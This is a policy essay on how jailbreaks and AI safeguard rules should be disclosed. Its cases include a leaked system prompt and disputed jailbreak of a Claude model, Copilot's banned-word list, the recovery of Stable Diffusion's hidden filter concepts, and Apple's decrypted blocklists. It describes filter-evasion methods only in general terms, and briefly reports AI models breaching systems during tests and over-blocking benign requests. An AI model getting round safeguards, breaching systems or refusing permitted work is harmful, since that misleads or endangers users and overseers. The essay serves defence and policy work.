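Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, by alphasignalai, reports that within about a day a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator posted what he described as the model's full system prompt, and that jailbreak claims followed the next day. These accounts don't mention an embargo or a private report to Anthropic first.

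The posted prompt ran to 1,585 lines. It covered the model's personality, tone, refusals and safety classifiers, and when to hand a request to a different model. Anthropic already publishes a short core prompt. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* describes the leaked text as the full product version, which adds instructions for features such as memory and tools.

The jailbreak claims were more serious. Pliny said that Fable 5 had given useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted several screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic said that Pliny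 had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which has long been possible with nearly all language models, and that the separate classifiers were still working.

Anthropic also examined the posted examples. It said that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

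Outsiders had little way to settle this, because only Anthropic could search its records and everyone else had just screenshots and a denial. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that someone had bypassed the restriction and did not mention Anthropic's reply. Matthias Urlichs, commenting on the post, doubted that the episode meant much, because most users lack Pliny's experience and tricks. That is reassuring only as long as Pliny doesn't share the tricks. If a jailbreak takes rare skill to find but none to copy, publishing it helps attackers more than publishing one that is easy to find.

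The dispute resembles the middle stage of Schneier's history, in which a finder announces a flaw and the company denies that it matters. Anthropic responded to the publicity within days with a detailed public answer, which explained which safeguards it relies on most. But it promised no fix in that answer, since it denied that its core safeguards had failed. The US government also acted against Fable 5 that week, but CNAS traces this to reports that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken the model, so the government's action is not good evidence of what Pliny's posts achieved.

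Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Pliny posted another claimed system prompt within hours. Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak* puts its length at more than 270,000 characters. If the prompt is genuine, whatever Anthropic did after June had not stopped people from extracting such text. A system prompt is a poor secret by Carlini and colleagues' test, and Anthropic's statement that its strongest protections are elsewhere suggests that it does not depend on keeping the prompt secret.

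A published system prompt can also help users understand a model's refusals. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, tested an example from the new Claude prompt. Claude declined to put Sonic the Hedgehog on a birthday banner and offered an original character instead, as the example had led him to expect. A user who knows the instruction can tell that such a refusal is deliberate and can object to the rule itself.

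### Use before a fix

The main objection to full disclosure is that attackers can use a published weakness before anyone repairs it. Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* tells supporters to admit that full disclosure "helps the bad guys", since exploits for ordinary software can appear within hours or days of publication. Attackers may be able to use a jailbreak immediately, because the published text can itself be the working attack. CNAS counts the spread of a jailbreak as part of its severity and puts openly published prompts at the top of the scale, so by that measure posting a working prompt makes the jailbreak more severe.

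Schneier accepts that attackers learn of a flaw at the same time as everyone else, unless they already knew, but thinks the benefits of disclosure usually far outweigh that risk. People who know about a flaw can judge their own risk, choose a different product and press the company to improve. Securosis adds that without full disclosure many vendors would hide flaws and avoid the expense of patching.

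This reply is somewhat stronger for hosted AI systems. Code Red spread through computers whose owners had not installed a month-old patch, but a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the safeguard for every user at once. If it can do that within a day of publication, attackers have only that day to exploit the weakness. The argument fails for models that people have downloaded, because those copies don't change, and for any jailbreak that takes months to fix.

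Immediate publication helps chatbot users less than it helped the system administrators who read Bugtraq, who could switch off a faulty program themselves. Usually only the developer of a hosted chatbot can repair or withdraw its safeguard, and a private report would have given the developer the same technical details. Publishing a working jailbreak immediately therefore mostly adds pressure on the developer. Schneier's history suggests that a vague public warning creates too little pressure, because the company can call the flaw theoretical. But a finder can also answer that denial by having an independent tester reproduce the jailbreak and publish the result without the prompt.

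## The case for publishing the rules but not the bypasses

Some people who would keep a working bypass private still want a chatbot's filter lists, refusal rules and system prompts to be public. They argue that anyone whose requests a system refuses is entitled to know what it refuses. The usual objection is that a list of what a system blocks also shows what it doesn't block.

### Why users should know the rules

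Governments publish their laws partly because people cannot follow or challenge a rule they have never seen. A safeguard on a popular product can also limit what millions of people write, draw or look up. If the system refuses without giving a reason, a user can't tell whether they broke a rule, worded the request badly or hit a bug.

Secrecy can also hide rules that the public would reject. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) points out that OpenAI had described the filter on its DALL·E image generator without listing the concepts it blocked, and that this had raised concerns about hidden censorship. Those concerns may have been unfounded, but without a published list, outsiders could not check, and OpenAI could not easily show that it had done nothing wrong.

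Published rules help people who build products on someone else's model decide which safeguards to add. For example, someone making a drawing app for children needs to know whether the model's own filter blocks gore as well as nudity.

A company might answer that it owes nobody this information, since newspapers don't publish lists of the stories they turn down and dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. This is a fair answer when users have plenty of alternatives and can see what the product refuses. It is weaker when the filter is built into a phone, which is harder to switch away from, or when it works silently, because people can't leave over a rule they don't know about.

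These reasons mostly don't apply to bypasses. The garden shop's customers can learn everything about its rules without seeing the phrasing that defeats them. The difficult case is a finder who wants to prove that a safeguard works differently from its published rules. If the safeguard blocks too much, the finder can publish the harmless requests it blocked. If it blocks too little, the proof is a harmful request it let through, which is close to a bypass, so the finder can describe the gap in general terms and give the exact request only to the developer.

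### What a list leaves out

The objection is correct for a filter that matches exact words, because anyone who sees that the shop blocks "recall" but not "safety notice" knows which phrase to use.

Publishing the list helps an attacker more when the gap is hard to find without it. On most systems, an attacker can try a synonym in a few seconds, so the list saves little work. The list helps more if the developer monitors use and closes the accounts of people who keep probing, because an attacker can read it without risking an account.

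A general rule reveals little, but a list of every organism and technique that a developer blocks would show which of them its experts consider most dangerous and what the developer had overlooked. The case for publishing complete lists is therefore strong for insults and political terms but weak for weapons, where a summary would tell ordinary users most of what they need to know.

### Copilot's blocked words

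GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it came with a coded list of 1,170 words. NYU's *Banned* explains that the list stopped Copilot from responding to or producing text that contained any of the words. The list was meant for offensive terms, but it also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

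GitHub had stored the words as hashes, which are codes computed from text that are hard to turn back into the text. Copilot could hash each word it processed and check the result against the list, so the software never had to contain a readable slur. But anyone else could hash a guess, such as "communist", and check it the same way. A secret shipped to users' machines rarely stays secret, because the machine needs it to apply the rule and the owner can inspect the machine.

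Dolan-Gavitt posted the words in a simple cipher to keep them out of search results. Readers could still decode the list, but people searching for something else would not land on a page of slurs. A finder can therefore limit the offence a list causes without withholding it from the public.

Dolan-Gavitt called the filter "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries looked meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. He suspected that, altruism aside, companies did not want to be the subject of the next viral thread about AI going wrong. The list can't prove a motive, but programmers could use it to argue about one. It also explained why suggestions stopped when a user typed the name of a country.

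Publication did not end the blocking. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a thread on GitHub's forum, users later complained that Copilot stopped working on code containing words such as "gender" or "sex". One worked in fashion, where age and gender are ordinary data categories. Another reported it as a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented", and a third wrote that it was still happening and seemed unlikely to stop. The exposure gave users an explanation, but apparently did not lead GitHub to document the filter well enough for users to find it.

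The thread also contains a small example of the objection. One reply suggested bypassing the filter by slightly changing the blocked word, but the suggestion was meant to help a programmer finish ordinary work.

### Stable Diffusion's hidden concepts

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, in August 2022. Three days before the public release, its developers added a safety filter that replaced explicit images with black ones. The filter's code was public, but the developers disguised the 17 concepts it checked for.

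The filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both images and text into long lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP gives a picture and a matching caption similar embeddings. The developers stored one embedding for each forbidden concept, without the words that had produced it. The filter then measured how close each new image was to each concept using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. It blocked an image x if

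cos(x, cᵢ) > tᵢ for at least one i from 1 to 17,

where cᵢ is the embedding of a hidden concept and tᵢ is the threshold for that concept.

Three more hidden embeddings, called "special care concepts", made the filter stricter. Suppose that a concept had a threshold of 0.20 and an image scored 0.195. The image would normally pass. If it also resembled a special care concept, the filter might lower the threshold to 0.19 and block it. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

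Rando and colleagues guessed the concepts by running a long list of sexual and offensive words through CLIP and comparing the results with the stored embeddings. Security researchers call this a dictionary attack, and it also works on weak passwords. Here the attack recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two.

All 17 concepts concerned sex or nudity. The special care concepts all described children. The filter did not check for violence or gore, even in images of children.

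An app builder who saw the words "safety filter" could easily have assumed that it covered violence. Rando and colleagues argued that the missing documentation had kept app builders from assessing the risk and adding stronger filters where needed. They also found that the filter sometimes blocked images from harmless prompts. It blocked 8 of 15 images made from a prompt about Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz instead, or just said "a man" or "a woman". The test was small, but app builders would want to know about a difference that large.

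Rando and colleagues reported their findings to the Stable Diffusion team and to the researchers who had added the model to the software of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The team acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said it had disguised the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues called this a valid point but thought the disadvantages outweighed it. Copilot's list had already used a gentler solution, a simple cipher, which also keeps people from reading explicit words by accident.

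After the paper came out, its authors learned that a plain list of the concepts was already online. LAION, a group that builds open datasets for AI, had put it in a repository that the Stable Diffusion code did not link to. The developers had not mentioned this list when someone asked them directly what the hidden concepts were. The list did not explain how the filter used the concepts, and it included five special care concepts, while Stable Diffusion used three. The information was public, but of little use to an app builder who didn't know where to look or what it meant.

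This case gives the objection little support, because hiding the list of concepts did not stop Rando and colleagues from finding the filter's weaknesses. They could discover the gap by asking for violent images and seeing that the filter let them through. They also found a general way to get nudity past the filter that did not require knowing the concepts.

They published that method too, with examples, which goes beyond publishing the rules. The extra risk was probably modest, because anyone running the open-source code on their own computer could remove the filter entirely. The risk was higher for apps whose owners relied on the filter and whose users could not switch it off. A warning that the filter missed violence and some nudity would have been enough to show those owners that they needed another safeguard.

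Rando and colleagues recommended that developers keep a public, regularly updated account of their safeguards' known weaknesses and name a contact for reports. Such an account can contain either rules or bypasses. A statement that the filter does not detect violence helps an app builder choose another filter, while a prompt that reliably defeats the filter mainly helps people who want the forbidden images. The paper reports that the filter's developers acknowledged the problems, but it mentions no commitment to document or replace the filter.

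### Apple's decrypted files

Apple had only outlined the safeguards for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers. Its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), mentions content filtering and "locale-specific evaluation", meaning tests adapted to different places. Learn Prompting's *Apple's Ethical AI* describes an internal scheme that sorts risks into 12 main categories and 51 subcategories.

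Some of the details had come out earlier. Willison (2024) quoted instructions that appeared to belong to a filter for Apple's image generator. The instructions were for a model to label each request safe or unsafe, and they listed twelve unsafe categories, including drugs, gore and weapons. These rules were still fairly general.

In July 2025 someone using the name BlueFalconHD posted decrypted copies of Apple's safety files on GitHub. The files contained the specific words and phrases behind the general categories, with separate lists for different features and languages. trebligdivad, a Hacker News commenter, noticed that one file had many entries for avoiding the topic of death alongside rules for capitalising Apple's brand names.

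In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, one reader compared Apple's American and Danish blocklists for suggested email replies. Both lists blocked phrases such as "white people" and "illegal immigrant", each in its own language. The reader had expected words that matter more in Danish prejudice, such as "migrant", and concluded that Apple mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity in America. That is a guess, since Apple may have translated the American list as a starting point, and a word list is not the same as locale-specific evaluation. But Danish users had no way to raise the question before the files came out.

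Another reader suggested that developers could copy the rules to make their own systems harder to use for racism and sexism. Critics could also use the rules to find groups that Apple had failed to protect from insults. Finding these gaps would help the people the rules are supposed to protect.

The clearest example for the objection also comes from the files. A Hacker News reader noticed that they did not seem to include "unalive", a common internet euphemism for killing or suicide. Someone could use the word to avoid the filter, but anyone likely to do so probably knew it already, because it became popular as a way to get past social media filters. Its absence from a word list also doesn't show that Apple's other safeguards would miss it.

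One Tildes reader at first thought the files came from a system that scans people's devices for illegal content, and worried that criminals could use the files to disguise such content. The reader then corrected the mistake. The files belonged to Apple's assistant features. Raw files from an undocumented system are easy to misread, so an accurate explanation from the developer serves readers better. It is unclear whether Apple changed the lists after their release.

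### When developers publish the rules themselves

Anthropic publishes system prompts, which gives people an alternative to leaks, although the Fable 5 text that Pliny posted was much longer than the official prompt. In its July 2026 account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic writes that it does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt and does not consider this a cybersecurity risk.

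The same account fills in the four categories of cybersecurity request that the model's classifiers distinguish:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by attacking them, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
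| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will happen |

Publishing the reasons for the rules is as useful as publishing the prohibited categories. Anthropic prohibits some methods that defenders use regularly because it believes they help attackers far more than defenders. It blocks authorised attack tests for now because it cannot yet tell professionals from impostors. A professional tester who gets a refusal therefore knows that it is deliberate and what would have to change before such tests are allowed. Someone whose request for log analysis is refused can tell that this is probably a mistake and report it. Copilot's users had no such guide when the word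 "gender" stopped their suggestions.

Anthropic also lists subjects that these classifiers do not cover, including fraud, cheating in games and solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A would-be fraudster learns very little about gaps in the safeguards from this list, because Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of these subjects and that it considers others harmless, but does not say which are which.

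The table still leaves users uncertain, because Anthropic warns that the classifiers' behaviour may change. Under one rule, Fable 5 should not find software flaws that other widely available models can't, so a request it refuses today could become acceptable when a competitor releases a stronger model. In the low-risk category, a security researcher can't predict whether a particular request will get through.

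Anthropic treats bypasses differently. Its draft scale for jailbreak severity, like CNAS's, rates a technique as more serious once it is public.

A developer that publishes voluntarily also decides what to leave out. Copilot's filter blocked the word "Palestine", for example, but a summary of the filter might have mentioned only "offensive terms". Finders can test such a summary against the system's behaviour, and lawmakers can require developers to publish more.

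### What the law makes developers publish

Three recent sets of rules require some publication, but only about the most serious dangers. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

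New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The revised text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models. Its safety chapter deals with "systemic risks" such as threats to public health and security, and the European Commission notes that this chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

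All three rely on a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces severe risks. They differ in how much of it the public sees:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same | Signatories with the most advanced models, unless all their models are similar to or safer than ones already judged safe |
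| What the public learns about safeguards | How the developer "approaches" applying them and checking that they are adequate | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same subjects | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, with a high-level description of the safeguards |
| What the developer may remove | What it must withhold to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | The same | What would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
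| Must it explain the removals? | Yes, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow | Yes, on the same terms | The publication rule does not require it |

The two state laws also require each new frontier model to come with a report that states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

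These permissions to redact largely match the position that developers should publish the rules but not the bypasses. A developer can announce that it filters requests about biological weapons and withhold the filter's threshold. The trade secret exception goes further, because it could cover a word list that would help no attacker. The duty to explain redactions provides some protection against this, because a critic who reads that a company removed a passage for commercial reasons can at least ask what public danger its release would have caused.

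European regulators see more than the public. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of a model's safeguards. This restricted sharing lets an official body check the details on the public's behalf. The two state laws require developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years.

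Publishing a rule also has legal consequences. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original law allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Penalties make developers' promises more believable but also encourage cautious lawyers to keep them vague. New York's demand for detail may limit that tendency more than California's wording does. An analysis by the California State Assembly says SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency for safety.

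None of these rules would clearly have revealed the three hidden lists. Neither a programming assistant that stops at "Palestine" nor a missing gore filter threatens 50 lives. The state laws' requirement to publish general restrictions on use more naturally refers to a product's terms of use than to word lists. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that Apple has not signed the EU code. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. The garden shop trains no model of its own, so it could keep "recall" on its filter list without telling anyone.

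## The case for telling the developer first and publishing later

Advocates of coordinated disclosure want anyone who finds a working jailbreak to tell the developer privately first, so that attackers don't learn of it while the developer is still working on a fix. They also want the finder to publish after a fixed time, so that the developer can't bury the finding.

A fixed end to the wait before publication matters most when a developer ignores the report. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, at the safety address the company gives for such problems. He included redacted screenshots as evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

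Well-connected finders also have trouble. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious a finding is, choose their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. They suspect that fear of lawsuits is one reason developers stay silent, and cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence. A deadline puts pressure on a silent company because the finder can publish once it passes, even if the company has ignored the report.

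### Four changes for developers

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked developers to make four changes immediately. The changes would narrow the non-disclosure agreements that most jailbreak bounties require. Finders would still keep full prompts and harmful outputs private, but could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period had passed. They could also tell governments and any other developer whose models had the same weakness.

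Developers would publish the rubric they use to grade jailbreaks, in enough detail that an outside expert, such as a biosecurity specialist, could tell whether a finding counts as severe. A finder who disagreed with the grade could ideally appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule that expert only if its leaders signed off, and it would include the case in published statistics so that outsiders could see whether it regularly downgraded findings.

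Reporting routes would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Some programmes now run for only a month or two and cover one type of attack or one product, so people who find a jailbreak outside that scope, or while the programme is closed, can't use them to report it.

Developers would also routinely share jailbreak data and defences with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged a sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it.

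These changes would leave each developer in charge of grading and fixing its own jailbreaks. A developer could still do nothing about a jailbreak, but it could no longer stop whoever found it from eventually reporting that inaction publicly.

### One report through a clearinghouse

For the medium term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose creating a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports and deal with all the affected developers on the finder's behalf. No such organisation exists yet.

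The finder who got the garden shop's chatbot to explain how to hurt someone with pesticides discovers that similar phrasings work on three developers' flagship models and for many other questions about poisons. On 1 March she sends one report to the clearinghouse. Its staff check her identity, and she agrees not to publish the prompts or the harmful answers.

The staff reproduce the jailbreak and grade it using a rubric that all the leading developers helped write. They can't judge whether the instructions would work, so they ask a toxicologist. The toxicologist says most of them would, so the jailbreak gets a high grade.

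On 10 March the clearinghouse notifies all three developers and the relevant government agencies at the same time, and the embargo begins. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say only that the embargo should be long enough to allow reasonable time for a fix. In this case it lasts 60 days.

Developer A trains its guard model to catch the phrasings by 24 March. It gives its training examples to the clearinghouse, which shares them with the other developers. Developer B uses them and finishes its fix on 14 April. Developer C makes no changes, replying that anyone could find the same information in a library.

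The embargo ends on 9 May. The finder publishes an account under her own name, describing the general type of jailbreak, the harm it could do and which developers have fixed it. She also receives a bounty funded by the participating developers. The clearinghouse adds the case to its public statistics on how many jailbreaks each model has had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. For this case, the statistics list a fix time of 14 days for A, 35 days for B and no fix for C.

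Project Zero would publish the technical details of an unfixed software flaw at this point. The finder who used the clearinghouse keeps her prompts private, so attackers learn less, but C also faces less pressure to fix the jailbreak. The main risk to C is to its reputation, and that risk matters only if customers, journalists or regulators read the statistics. Software companies once dismissed reported flaws as theoretical, but C will find that harder to do because people outside the company have reproduced the jailbreak.

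The garden shop hears nothing until 9 May. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have the clearinghouse notify AI labs and governments, but they don't mention the businesses that rent the models. A shop that rents from A or B probably doesn't need to know sooner, since the developer can fix the problem for all its customers. A shop that rents from C, however, spends two months offering a chatbot that can help a poisoner, and might have changed supplier if warned.

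### FLARE-AI and the problem of many recipients

For now, finders who want to warn several developers have to contact each one themselves. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclose.io project, describes universal jailbreaks in leading models as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

The developers don't necessarily coordinate with each other either. In late July 2026, a testing company called Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular regards the breaches as one issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately, with Google last, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). The issue was not a weakness in a safeguard, but if it had been a shared jailbreak, the first company to announce it could have alerted attackers while the others were still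 working on a fix.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) wrote that many researchers reported a flaw to just one developer or to nobody, and called for a coordination centre to pass reports to everyone affected. Longpre, Appel and others then built FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool released in mid-2026.

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems at AI developers, security agencies and AI incident databases. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous, and nine allowed public disclosure. Eight coordinated with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

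The forms also covered very different things. The shortest, OpenAI's security form, had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues security flaws, had 53. Organisations that receive reports said they urgently need to know whether the finder has already published or is about to, because this affects which reports they handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this information.

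Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Others came from universities, bug bounty platforms and coordination bodies such as CERT/CC. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They wanted a short form, while the people who would receive the reports wanted more detail. Developers, for instance, need to know which version of a model the finder used and whether they used it through a website, an API or another company's product.

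FLARE-AI deals with this by changing its questions to fit the case. The finder with the pesticide jailbreak would first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answered yes to the last, the form would direct her to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Her answers to the other two would determine which questions came next. She could fill in up to 30 fields, but only six would be required.

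When she names the three affected models, FLARE-AI suggests their developers as recipients, along with relevant security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. She chooses among them, and the software sends them all the same machine-readable report. She can also download the report and send it herself.

FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. A central collection of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for attackers, and a clearinghouse that graded jailbreaks and shared training examples would have to keep and protect one.

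The tool delivers a report but can't make anyone reply or fix anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a first step towards their clearinghouse, partly because it can send reports into CERT/CC's existing process. They add that it depends on developers choosing to take part. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research how it affects the number of reports and the speed of handling them.

### Who decides what counts as a flaw

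Reporting a flaw to every affected developer can still achieve nothing if the developers deny that there is a problem. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, think it is harder to settle whether a flaw exists in AI than in ordinary software, because everyone expects AI models to make some mistakes. For example, a simple method for getting any email past a spam filter would be a flaw worth reporting, even though a filter that misses one email is working normally.

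One proposal is to judge each model against its own documentation. The developer would publish a model card stating the system's intent (what it is for and how well it should perform) and its scope, including known problems the developer can't or won't fix in the next year. Unexpected behaviour that contradicts the card would count as a flaw.

A card for Stable Diffusion's safety filter could have made clear whether its failure to check for gore was a flaw. It would have been one if the developers had promised images that were safe for children. If they had instead listed violence as a known gap, a complaint about it would have been out of scope, but app builders would have had the warning they needed.

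Under this scheme, a finder submits the inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer checks whether the examples support the report and whether they violate the card. It can reject the report as out of scope, or on statistical grounds if the finder picked a few unusual failures. The finder can then appeal to an independent panel. If the developer says confidential data disproves the claim, the panel can examine the data without showing it to the finder. Such a panel might have helped settle the argument over Pliny's Fable 5 posts.

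Developers could write their cards to exclude every embarrassing problem. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by extending the card to any use that becomes common, even if the developer never planned for it. When a report concerns such a use, the panel could also decide that a problem outside the card's scope deserves public disclosure because of the harm it could do.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would grade every report, while Cattell and colleagues' panel would hear only appeals. The panel would have less work, but the developer would make the first decision and could delay it. A deadline would limit that delay. Cattell and colleagues give the example of researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal training data, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days.

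British officials support reporting programmes but have been more cautious about how public the programmes should be. In September 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post on adapting software disclosure to AI safeguards. They thought bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

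The two agencies advised developers to define clearly what counts as a successful bypass, to deal with the weaknesses their own staff can find before inviting outsiders, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. According to Professional Security, they were also concerned that a company without sound basic practices might mishandle reports.

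They left several questions open, including how to judge a bypass without knowing where the model will be used, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how public the programmes should be. They therefore endorse private reporting more clearly than publication after a deadline.

### Apple and Anthropic in practice

RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference, followed the usual order by telling Apple about a weakness in Apple Intelligence before publishing it. Its researchers had found an attack that got past the filters and the model's own safeguards in 76% of tests with 100 random prompts. An attacker could have used it to make the model on someone's phone or computer misbehave inside other apps, possibly exposing health records or family videos. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million people already used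 apps that were open to the attack.

RSAC reported the weakness to Apple on 15 October 2025 through Apple's security research portal. Apple added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, and the finding became public in April 2026, nearly six months after the report. RSAC had seen no evidence that attackers used the weakness. That doesn't prove that keeping the finding private prevented attacks, since perhaps nobody else had found the method. But publishing earlier would have done little to protect users, who could only have avoided the affected apps.

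RSAC doesn't mention a deadline, so this case supports private notice more than it supports fixed time limits. The wait was almost twice Project Zero's 90 days. Since the model runs on people's own devices, anyone who had not installed the update was still exposed when RSAC published. Petros Efstathopoulos of RSAC told The Register (2026) that Apple's fix stopped this attack, but he called the wider problem "cat and mouse". Apple did not answer The Register's questions.

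Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 when it brought the model back in the summer of 2026. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, though Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Anthropic also promised a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and said it would start deploying temporary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

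Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise these terms but note that Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons still requires an NDA. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government acted against Fable 5. They also write that people who find a weapons jailbreak outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report it. This is slightly overstated, since Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

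The cyber programme's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, don't set a deadline for Anthropic to agree to publication. Finders could reasonably ask for a limit like the 30 or 45 days that Anthropic gives other people to fix their software.

### What a deadline means without a fix

The main objection to coordinated disclosure is that a deadline only works if somebody can fix the problem. A software company can usually correct the faulty code, but an AI developer may have to retrain a model, and Cattell and colleagues warn that a problem fixed in one version can return in the next. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If the deadline arrives without a fix, publishing the method helps attackers. But if the finder keeps extending the embargo, the developer gets the indefinite secrecy that deadlines are meant to prevent.

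Advocates such as Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can often block a particular jailbreak, or a whole class of them, even if they can't prevent them all. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop a technique that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic had the classifier ready within three weeks of the government's action, so a 60-day embargo would have been long enough.

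Some jailbreaks will take longer to fix. For those, the advocates would disclose that the weakness exists but withhold the instructions for using it. In the invented case, the finder could tell the public that developer C's model is still unfixed without giving anyone the prompts. Cattell and colleagues similarly propose that developers use the model card to list problems they can't fix.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, set rules for its own staff in its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing. The two sides may agree to a longer wait if the developer is making a genuine effort. Developers that retaliate against researchers or offer them no safe harbour may get no advance notice.

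Transluce decides case by case how to disclose most other problems with a model's behaviour. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If a chatbot tends to flatter its users, for example, publishing early could help people choose a better product and would barely help attackers. Transluce may also withhold dangerous details, especially for models that people have already downloaded and nobody can patch.

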